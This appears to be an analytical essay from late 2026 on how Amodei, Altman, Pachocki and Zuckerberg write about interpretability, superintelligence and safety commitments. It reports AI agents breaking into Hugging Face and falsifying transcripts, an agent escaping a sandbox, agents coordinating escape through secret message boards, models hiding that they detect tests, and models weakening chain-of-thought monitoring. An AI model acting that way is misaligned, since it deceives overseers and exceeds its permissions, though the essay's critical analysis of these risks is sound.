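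Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He warns that Anthropic will try to sell it to industries that value explanations, so competitors who don't want Anthropic to have that advantage should invest too. He also invites academics to work on it, especially neuroscientists, who would find artificial neurons much easier to measure than real ones.

Amodei opposes laws that would make companies scan their models with interpretability tools, because the methods are so new that a law could hardly specify what to do. He supports requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He also wants controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies can use part of a one- or two-year lead in AI to let interpretability catch up.

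"We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," Amodei writes near the beginning, and the rest of the essay follows from that. He describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. Somebody who wants interpretability to win could speed it up or slow the models down, and he asks almost entirely for the first. In a footnote he compares slowing the companies in democratic countries to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought it might become just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger appeared, and that interpretability itself was the likeliest source of such evidence. (In September 2026 he began to argue for slowing capabilities after all.)

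Amodei recommends his proposals partly because they have "few meaningful downsides", which makes them easier to support but poor evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice. Interpretability could also open markets to the company, such as mortgage lending, where opaque models can't be used because lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic does devote researchers and computing power to interpretability that it could have used to make its models more capable, but Amodei doesn't say how much.

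Two passages come closer to a real restraint. Amodei thinks these scans will probably be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, though he doesn't promise to hold a model back if the scans aren't ready. In another footnote he argues that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on what interpretability tools report, because a model trained that way might pass the tools' checks while keeping its faults. A company that follows this advice gives up a training method that might work. But "very hesitant" allows exceptions, and outsiders can't watch the training.

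### Where the research stood in late 2026

By then, Anthropic was using interpretability on the models it sells. In an October update to its safety roadmap, it wrote that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, their tool picked up cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. An auditor who read only the model's answers would miss this, and would not know whether its good behaviour would last outside the test. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training ties its explanations only loosely to the truth.

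The older tools are still awkward to use. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, reports that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or other matters unrelated to safety. One project tried averaging the model's activity over a whole turn of conversation before looking for features. An AI judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time when asked which described a turn more completely. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, scoring 74% against 95% for ordinary features.

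The biggest change is in the goals of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the researchers used to aim mainly at understanding models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year they had moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may learn less and less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude had misbehaved on real computer systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

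Anthropic has therefore lowered the priority of the scan Amodei hoped for early in his essay, which would "fully reveal" a model's inner workings. It still aims to detect faults and, if anything, gives that aim a higher priority than before. This is more a change of method than a retreat, since detecting most faults never strictly required a full understanding of the model.

Google DeepMind's researchers had made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes their move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects when it is being tested, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Two competing labs reached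 much the same conclusion, so the difficulty of the science probably explains Anthropic's change better than any loss of interest in safety.

Researchers are again arguing about what they should study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition, including an example he found with Olah in 2019. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function. If he is right, the outlook for interpretability is much better than Amodei's history of the field implies. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) replied that nobody outside the labs knows whether the result applies to the labs' unpublished designs.

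Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons on practical safety tasks. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also bears on Amodei's hope of finding out what dangerous knowledge a model has, because most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous facts seemed to hide the facts instead of removing them.

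Other companies have taken up some of this work, whether or not Amodei's essay influenced them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal numbers, as the first layer of its internal monitoring. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a serious incident in which investigators apparently had no view of the models' internals. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those they evaluated. Henry searched the 91-page report by the evaluator METR and found no use of the word "interpretability", which is weak evidence that the investigators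 did not examine the models' internals. Still, the falsified transcripts illustrate Amodei's argument for looking inside models better than any example he had in 2025.

### Whether Anthropic could miss the target

Anthropic's audits show that interpretability can detect some important problems, but not that it reliably detects most of them, because case studies of problems the auditors found don't measure how many they missed.

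The target's wording makes it hard to judge whether Anthropic has met it. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Checking whether a tool detects "most" problems would require a complete list of a model's problems, which nobody has. Amodei doesn't say how often a tool must succeed to count as reliable, or whether interpretability has to find the problem without help from other methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that some misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, but Anthropic could say that and still claim to detect most problems.

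Anthropic has set a more precise goal elsewhere. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a goal from February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic would judge success by a report comparing the two sets of findings. It declared the goal complete in October, reporting that the system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 pairings of a forbidden question with a version of the safeguards. Anthropic judged its own result, but it had at least described beforehand what would count as failure.

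The planted-flaw test could supply a similar standard for interpretability. Researchers could plant different flaws in a hundred models, leave another hundred alone, and count how many flaws auditors found and how often they raised false alarms, with and without tools for looking inside the models. A bad score would be strong evidence that the target hadn't been met, but a good score wouldn't prove that it had, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

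Developers also have to act on the problems they detect, by fixing them or holding the model back. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described the last two, both alignment problems, in its published safety reports.

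## Altman and OpenAI on abundance, superintelligence and shared benefit

Until late 2026, Altman's essays were mostly about how much AI the world would have, how cheap it would be and who would get to use it. He mentioned safety in nearly all of them, usually as something developers would have to work out along the way. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's leaders began to sound much more worried, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, was the first to write about those worries at length.

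### The takeoff and the promised abundance

Altman's earlier essays contain most of his themes. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) reports the estimate he gave in *The Intelligence Age*. In *Reflections*, from January 2025, Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that works at human level in many fields, and was turning towards superintelligence. A month later, in *Three Observations*, he admitted that safety and individual empowerment would sometimes conflict. He leaned towards empowerment because he thought the other likely path was authoritarian governments using AI to control their people.

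Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) by saying that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is past the event horizon. Takeoff is the start of recursive self-improvement, and an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with helping to popularize the word "singularity". In 2005 he predicted human-level AI for about 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

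Altman has several reasons to expect AI progress to accelerate. Scientists say AI makes them two or three times as productive, and some of the research it speeds up is on AI itself. AI revenue pays for more datacentres. Robots may eventually build other robots and the chip factories too. His forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and by the end of that year Landymore had mentioned an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

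But by using the image of an event horizon, Altman implies that the world can't turn back, and so skips the question of whether it should. Yet he concedes that the self-improvement he sees is only "larval" and isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code unaided. People could still have decided to slow down in June 2025, and he gives no argument that they shouldn't have.

Altman expects intelligence and energy to be "wildly abundant" by the 2030s, and thinks that with both, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Once machines build the datacentres, he says, AI should cost little more than the electricity it uses. He puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. He says whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies that were previously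 out of reach.

Most of Altman's reassurance rests on an argument about how change feels. He argues that exponential growth always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve, and that people who marvelled at a well-written paragraph soon start asking for a novel. Living through the singularity will therefore probably feel "impressive but manageable". He may well be right about the feeling, but a smooth curve can still pass a point that matters. For example, a model's skill at hiding things from its developers could grow a little with each version, and they might not notice anything odd in the year it became good enough to deceive them.

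Altman proposes a sequence of steps only near the end. He suggests that the best path "might be something like" solving alignment first, so that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on people's long-term collective wishes. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any one person, company or country hold too much of it.

Taken literally, this is a very strict ranking of safety. Nobody can give such a guarantee today, so a company that followed the steps in order would keep superintelligence from the public until researchers had solved a problem that might take decades. Altman doesn't draw that conclusion or say what OpenAI would do if it learned to build superintelligence before it learned to align it, which is the case where the order matters. His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling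 against their own long-term wishes. The example makes the idea easy to grasp, but people can delete an app, so it doesn't convey some researchers' worry about systems nobody can switch off.

### Computing power as the constraint

Altman returned to abundance in *Abundant Intelligence*, posted on 23 September 2025, where he presents computing capacity as the obstacle to AI's benefits. He writes that with ten gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. If there isn't enough capacity for both, someone will have to choose between them, and since no one wants to, he concludes, "let's go build". He wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and expects this to take years.

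Altman's choice between helping students and helping cancer patients is less stark than it sounds, because at a gigawatt a week, another ten gigawatts for whichever group came second would take ten weeks. He names no safety work that might justify building more slowly, but the post is short and deals with infrastructure, so the omission is weak evidence by itself.

In *Three Observations*, Altman argues that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each further step of the same size therefore multiplies the spending. If one step takes ten times the resources, two take a hundred times. Altman thinks investors should keep funding these steps because he believes the value of each one grows even faster than its cost. He also estimates that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that lower prices lead to much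 more use.

If he is right, spending more will keep paying off, and a company that looks only at the economics will have no reason to stop. Any limit has to come from something other than economics, such as a safety rule.

OpenAI's business depends on the same expansion. Altman wrote in September 2025 that more computing power was "the literal key to increasing revenue", and in its July 2026 post OpenAI explained that wider adoption brings in revenue, feedback from real use and a clearer view of demand. Wide access may also be good for humanity, but as long as the public benefit and OpenAI's commercial interest align, the company's praise of access can't show which it would put first if they conflicted.

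### The principles of April 2026 and the plan of June

Altman (2026) lists five principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety has no heading of its own. Some of it comes under empowerment, where he promises users broad freedom, but with caution while the evidence is uncertain and looser rules as more comes in. Most of the rest comes under resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with what AI makes possible. He argues that no lab can secure a good future alone. If AI makes it easier to create a new pathogen, for example, society will need defences that work against any pathogen.

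Altman writes in the document that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to make sure they have solved serious problems before it goes further. OpenAI would lose little ground by waiting if the other labs waited too. He can also imagine periods when the company trades some empowerment for more resilience, a mild change from February 2025, when he leaned toward empowerment. He gives no date or test for either kind of period.

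The Decoder read the principles as also justifying OpenAI's business decisions, and noted that under adaptability Altman reserves the right to change course. This seems fair, since he attributes the company's huge purchases of computing power, made while its revenue was relatively small, to a belief in universal prosperity. But he also promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, and readers could hold him to that if one of them quietly disappeared. TechRadar found it curious that AGI, the company's founding goal, came up only in passing. OpenAI was still interested in AGI, though, and six weeks later Altman and Pachocki promised a "personal AGI" to everyone on Earth.

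That promise is one of three goals Altman and Pachocki set in *Built for broad benefit*, along with accelerating the economy and building an automated AI researcher. They compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where people soon took electric light for granted but kept finding new uses for the power. They describe OpenAI as first a research lab, then a product company, and now a company in its third phase, trying to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and safe enough for everybody to use.

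Altman and Pachocki treat access as a kind of safety. They argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, so it is safer to let many people hold some of it and help build defences. In a footnote, they say cars became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests. They don't mention that many of these measures came only after a great many people had died on the roads.

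Wide access makes it harder for one company or government to dominate others. It offers much less protection against an AI that its own users can't control, and it gives more people a dangerous tool. Whether it makes people safer depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Amodei was more hopeful about the defenders in computer security than in biology.

The automated researcher is the riskiest of the three goals. Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. They defend this partly on safety grounds, because alignment is a hard research problem and they believe people will need AI's help to make enough progress on it. But an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes models more capable. Its supervisors would also have to judge its alignment work before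 they knew how to align it.

They answer that faster progress makes human judgement and public coordination more important. They want an international organization that could, among other things, help the world slow frontier development when necessary, and they admit that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. In 2023 OpenAI had already asked for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but it conceded that it didn't yet know how to let the public decide, and the June plan includes no method for doing so either.

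### Gradual release as a safety method

OpenAI's leaders have a serious argument that releasing AI early makes it safer. They call this practice *iterative deployment*, and Altman described it in *Reflections* as the best way to make an AI system safe.

The argument for gradual release is roughly that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so they have to watch it in real use. If each release is only somewhat more capable than the last, most mistakes will happen while the models are too weak to do great harm, and developers can correct them before the next release. Schools, legislators and security teams also get time to adjust to each level of capability. Altman writes in the 2026 principles that this can't be done "in a vacuum", because society and technology shape each other. A company that kept everything secret until it had a finished superintelligence would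 have to guess at the dangers and would then surprise everybody at once. He adds that, besides releasing models gradually, OpenAI still has to make its systems safe and work on alignment.

Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing because it didn't know how they would affect society. He now calls that worry misplaced. But GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so its harmlessness is little evidence that the same hesitation would be misplaced for a model that can break into computer systems.

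Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI videos, is a small example of the method. In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the app at length before launch, but could learn afterwards from what users and rightsholders actually did. The company promised the owners of fictional characters more control over who could generate them, and warned that some unwanted videos might still get through. OpenAI learned quickly, partly to the detriment of people who had never agreed to take part.

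When he launched the Sora app, Altman also said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using it, and he promised that OpenAI would discontinue the service if it couldn't achieve that. OpenAI would be the judge, but he had at least said what would count as failure and what would follow. He makes no promise this specific about superintelligence in any of his essays.

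Altman says that society needs time to adjust, and gradual release provides it only if the steps are small and far enough apart. Yet in *The Gentle Singularity* he imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. By September 2026, Pachocki expected further jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three years. It is hard to see how society could adjust to each new level of capability at that pace.

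The method also assumes that problems start after release and that people can repair the damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a more cautious launch schedule would not have prevented the break-in.

### Mowshowitz's objection

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz went through Altman's 2025 essay. He thanked Altman for publishing it and thought much of it was good. But he objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when "the default is for everything to be not fine". If Mowshowitz is right about the default, anyone who predicts a happy outcome ought to explain what will bring it about.

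Altman mostly offers reasons to stay calm. He says people will still love their families and swim in lakes, that they found new jobs after the industrial revolution, and that they get used to almost anything. These points are sensible for a technology that does what people want, but they have no bearing on whether developers can align a superintelligence. Altman says little about alignment except that developers need to achieve it.

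Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy would reject Mowshowitz's premise and might find Altman's tone realistic. But Altman doesn't argue that alignment will be easy, and he puts solving it first on his list. This suggests he expects it to take work, so even on his own view he owes readers more than reassurance.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained more crudely that Altman's thesis seems to be that AI is all upside. This overlooks what he says about jobs disappearing and his warning that some things will "go really wrong". A more sympathetic newsletter, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, pointed out that Altman starts persuading readers with his title, which suggests a big but manageable change.

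### Pachocki's warning

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when he and his colleague Szymon Sidor saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Three years later, he worries that nobody is prepared for what a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring.

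His main technical worry is generalization, or whether a model applies the values it learned in training to new situations. He sees a weakness in each of the two main ways developers teach those values. They can reward a model for behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still did other things that were clearly unacceptable. Developers can also build on the good conduct a model has picked up from its training text, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to turn its good-sounding reasoning into excuses.

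Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, OpenAI has to keep checking how its models behave. Its main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. The tool is becoming less reliable, partly because models need to write out less of their reasoning. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, and that they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning.

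He also warns that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that some agents will pursue their own objectives, bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. He says AI may help someone engineer a pathogen. He adds that a few people with a large computer may be able to do what once took thousands of experts, which could concentrate power to an extreme degree.

Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants widely mandated safety standards that companies must meet before continuing development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he asks governments to make international coordination a top priority. He expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident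 developers are in their monitoring, whereas a year earlier Altman had treated computing power as the constraint on progress.

He can point to some restraint at OpenAI. The company has tried to avoid training its models on their own written reasoning. It also hid that reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so that nobody would later pressure it to make the reasoning presentable. He acknowledges in a footnote that hiding the reasoning also made the model harder to copy, though he says this was the lesser reason. He also writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This goes further than Altman's April statement, in which OpenAI would wait together with others, but OpenAI would still decide when withholding was needed.

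Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. But he stresses that he doesn't think researchers should collectively accelerate AI research greatly, especially in the short term. His strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, though he warns against letting that become an excuse for recklessness.

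The essay's subject partly explains why this came from the chief scientist and not from Altman. Pachocki deals only with the first of OpenAI's three goals, getting through the next period of AI progress, so his essay was bound to be darker than one about all three. He also knows the technical evidence unusually well. On his blog, Altman credits him and Sidor with leading GPT-4's pretraining and, with two colleagues, driving the first ideas behind the reasoning models. Pachocki is hardly a dissident, since he had signed the June plan and OpenAI published his essay on its own site.

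Still, Altman runs the company, and he hadn't signed the essay by Pachocki, its chief scientist. OpenAI could gain a reputation for candour from Pachocki's warning while Altman stayed free to disagree. The essay is good evidence that people near the top of OpenAI are frightened, but weaker evidence of what the company will do. Altman did move in the same direction that month, saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz headed the first part of his response to Pachocki "An Excellent Warning".

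### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. Seventeen months earlier, Altman had ended his 2025 essay by hoping to scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence, so his stated position had changed considerably.

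They propose raising the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and requiring a lab to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which Pachocki worried about in September.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Labs can calculate it easily, and it is probably harder to dispute than most tests of ability. But it may miss some of what makes a model dangerous. Pachocki says that reasoning training unlocks abilities that a model didn't show before, and a score for predicting text may not capture them. It is also unclear how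 to turn perplexity into a limit "relative to people", since he writes that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to the human kind.

Constantin noticed that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a rising limit can still hold a company back in the meantime. But nobody has set the first limit, so the proposal doesn't yet restrict OpenAI.

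The post also describes one actual sacrifice. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't measure that loss, and a company might pause after an escape simply to repair its security. But OpenAI still gave up time while its competitors were free to continue.

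Choosing an actual number may be difficult even inside the company. Twelve days before the post appeared, Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". But they differed about the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

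## Zuckerberg on personal superintelligence and the spread of power

Zuckerberg treats wide access to AI as the main safety measure, whereas Altman and Pachocki treat it as one of several. In August 2026 he argued that the greatest danger is a few people controlling superintelligence, and that the way to avoid this is to give it to everyone. A year earlier he had described much the same future but said far less about danger.

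### The short letter of July 2025

In *Personal Superintelligence*, on Meta's site, Zuckerberg reports that the company's AI systems have slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence is "now in sight". He promises everyone a *personal superintelligence*, his term for very capable AI that each person directs towards their own goals. It would help people make things, have adventures and be better friends. People would use it mainly through devices such as glasses, which Meta sells. Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, put the letter at 616 words and complained that it said almost nothing.

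Zuckerberg does, however, criticise others in the industry, saying they want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Futurism, replied that Zuckerberg was wrong to think it matters whether Meta directs its AI towards mass automation. An employer with a personal superintelligence could tell it to replace the staff, and if Meta's AI refused, a competitor's might comply.

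Zuckerberg discusses safety in three sentences. He writes that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns", which he doesn't name, and that Meta will need to be rigorous about them and careful about what it releases as open source. But he adds that a free society requires empowering people as much as possible.

The remark about open source attracted the most attention. Meta had been publishing its models' weights, so anyone could download, run and alter them. Fortune (2025) noted that Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a positive AI future only a year earlier. His new caution might reflect worry about dangerous models, but it would also suit a company that was spending heavily on its next model and didn't want to give it away.

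### The argument for distribution

Zuckerberg tried out the title of his second letter in the Wall Street Journal, which on 28 July 2026 ran an opinion piece by Zuckerberg (2026), *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. The full version followed on Meta's site on 10 August and runs to about 6,500 words. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. People's values conflict, so no single AI can be benevolent to everybody.
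2. If one person, company, government or AI held the only superintelligence, everyone else would therefore be worse off.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check each other, as they do in markets and democracies.
4. Those who defend society have more computing power than those who attack it, so they will get more out of the same models.
5. The safest course is therefore to distribute superintelligence widely, and the most dangerous is for labs to train powerful models and keep them.

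The first premise is true but isn't enough to support his conclusion. His example of a badly aligned AI is a model that wouldn't help write to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. People disagree about standardized testing, but nearly all of them agree that an AI shouldn't kill them or seize their government. An AI could respect those limits without settling any of their other disagreements.

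To support the third premise, Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today. He gives similar examples about a business and computer security. PPC Land pointed out that he does not consider the case in between, where everyone has access but some have much more of it. His own plan would create this case, because Meta would offer a free version and sell extra computing power through an auction. A tenant with a free superintelligent lawyer would be better off than a tenant with none, but the landlord could still buy a hundred times as much legal thinking.

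The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the others. Zuckerberg writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than bad actors. So he does not want power spread evenly, and giving everyone the same models is not enough, because someone has to make sure the defenders stay ahead.

### Attack and defence

The argument is strongest for computer security. Many people can inspect widely used open software, find its faults and repair them. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which relied on openly available models to patch vulnerabilities while it handled a security incident. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that shared access to open models helps protect systems such as voting and benefits, though he otherwise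 finds Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch". If only a few companies had good defensive tools, a small hospital would depend on one of them choosing to help.

But once a flaw is found, a defender may have far more left to do than an attacker. Suppose an AI finds a hole in a program that a million organizations use. Criminals can exploit it the same afternoon, while the defenders have to write a repair, test it and get it installed everywhere. If 95% of the organizations install it within a week, which would be very good, 50,000 are still exposed, and a criminal needs only one of them to pay a ransom. Better AI speeds up the search for both sides and helps with writing the repair, but it helps much less with installing it, for example at a clinic that can't switch off an old machine its patients depend on.

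Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He says that wide access will "definitively" make systems more secure once superintelligence has made most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning provably free of certain faults. The worst danger may come before then. For the near term, he wants engineers to harden critical systems with early access to new models. This is sensible, but it works by giving defenders the models before attackers get them, which conflicts with giving everyone access at once.

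The argument is weaker still in biology, because a software fix can be copied for free, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics as an infection spreads. Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical risk separately and says that it calls for "additional humility". He wants tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. But if Amodei is right that the people who want to kill strangers usually lack the skill, that record is weak evidence about a future in which AI can teach them.

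Zuckerberg writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg never explains how this would work for an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. I think this is the most damaging objection anyone has made to the letter.

### AI that people might not control

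Zuckerberg also considers the risk that AI might take control, the first risk Amodei discusses in his January essay. Zuckerberg wants many agents with different owners, and several labs whose models have different values, so that the AIs keep each other in check. This helps only if the AIs compete with each other more than they cooperate against people. Platformer reported that OpenAI's agents had used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test, and had rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. Those agents all came from one company, so rival labs' agents might behave differently, but AIs evidently don't keep each other in check automatically.

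Recursive self-improvement makes the balance harder to keep. Zuckerberg thinks that any lab that won't let its AI work on improving itself will fall behind. He also writes that such an AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. His safeguard is for labs to commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. But if a self-improving system with 2% of the world's computing power became 100 times as efficient, it would have about twice the effective computing power of everyone else combined. A majority of the hardware therefore protects people only if they also get the efficiency gains quickly.

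He is more confident about alignment. He argues that people won't trust agents that work against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But users can reject only the misbehaviour they notice. An agent that handled someone's email perfectly for three years would earn their trust whether or not it would be reliable in an unfamiliar situation.

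Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, criticized the letter on this subject. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and Aguirre asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Chan and Ortutay reported that he wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Their article includes no answer from Meta.

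Zuckerberg (2026) came closest to replying in mid-September, when he posted on X about the debate over slowing down, though he didn't mention Aguirre. He argued that labs already have strong reasons to make their models safe, because customers avoid misaligned agents and courts can make companies pay for harm. He added that Meta had delayed Muse, its new AI, for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking other labs to do the same.

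That delay is the best evidence in either letter or the post that Meta will give something up. Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", so by his own account Meta gave up a lot by waiting several months. But he announced the delay only afterwards and didn't say what Meta had found or fixed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the company would have needed anyway. The post also doesn't answer Aguirre's question of how Meta could control a superintelligence, because incentives explain only why it would want to.

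### Early access for government, and open models for everyone else

Zuckerberg proposes that frontier labs lend the government technical staff and give it *intermediate training checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could study the model and repair vulnerable systems while the lab finished training it, so the public would get the model with little or no delay.

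Amodei's June plan would let the government block a dangerous model. Zuckerberg asks for no such power, and he opposes a fixed review timetable. An unfinished model may lack abilities that it acquires later in training, so an early review could miss the most important ones. He accepts that taking more time may be safer if American labs get more than a few months ahead. This is close to Amodei's position in January, which gave safety whatever time the race left over. Zuckerberg writes that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a larger national security problem than any specific issue that arises. In the interview reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he likewise said centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

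Zuckerberg's plan to let Meta's independent directors approve safety criteria could conflict with this ranking. As PPC Land observed, their review adds a step before release, and he warns in the same letter that even a month's delay could endanger America's lead. He doesn't say whether the review or a fast release should take priority if the directors want a delay that long.

Meta's releases give a better idea of how far it will take its argument. On the day of the letter, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, pointed out that the more capable Muse Spark was still available only through Meta's service. Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Meta released Muse Spark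 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would open that model.

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, about nine weeks after the letter. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with Glimmer's 30 billion. Meta gave the model extra safety training because a developer can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them, and those people can try to train the safeguards away.

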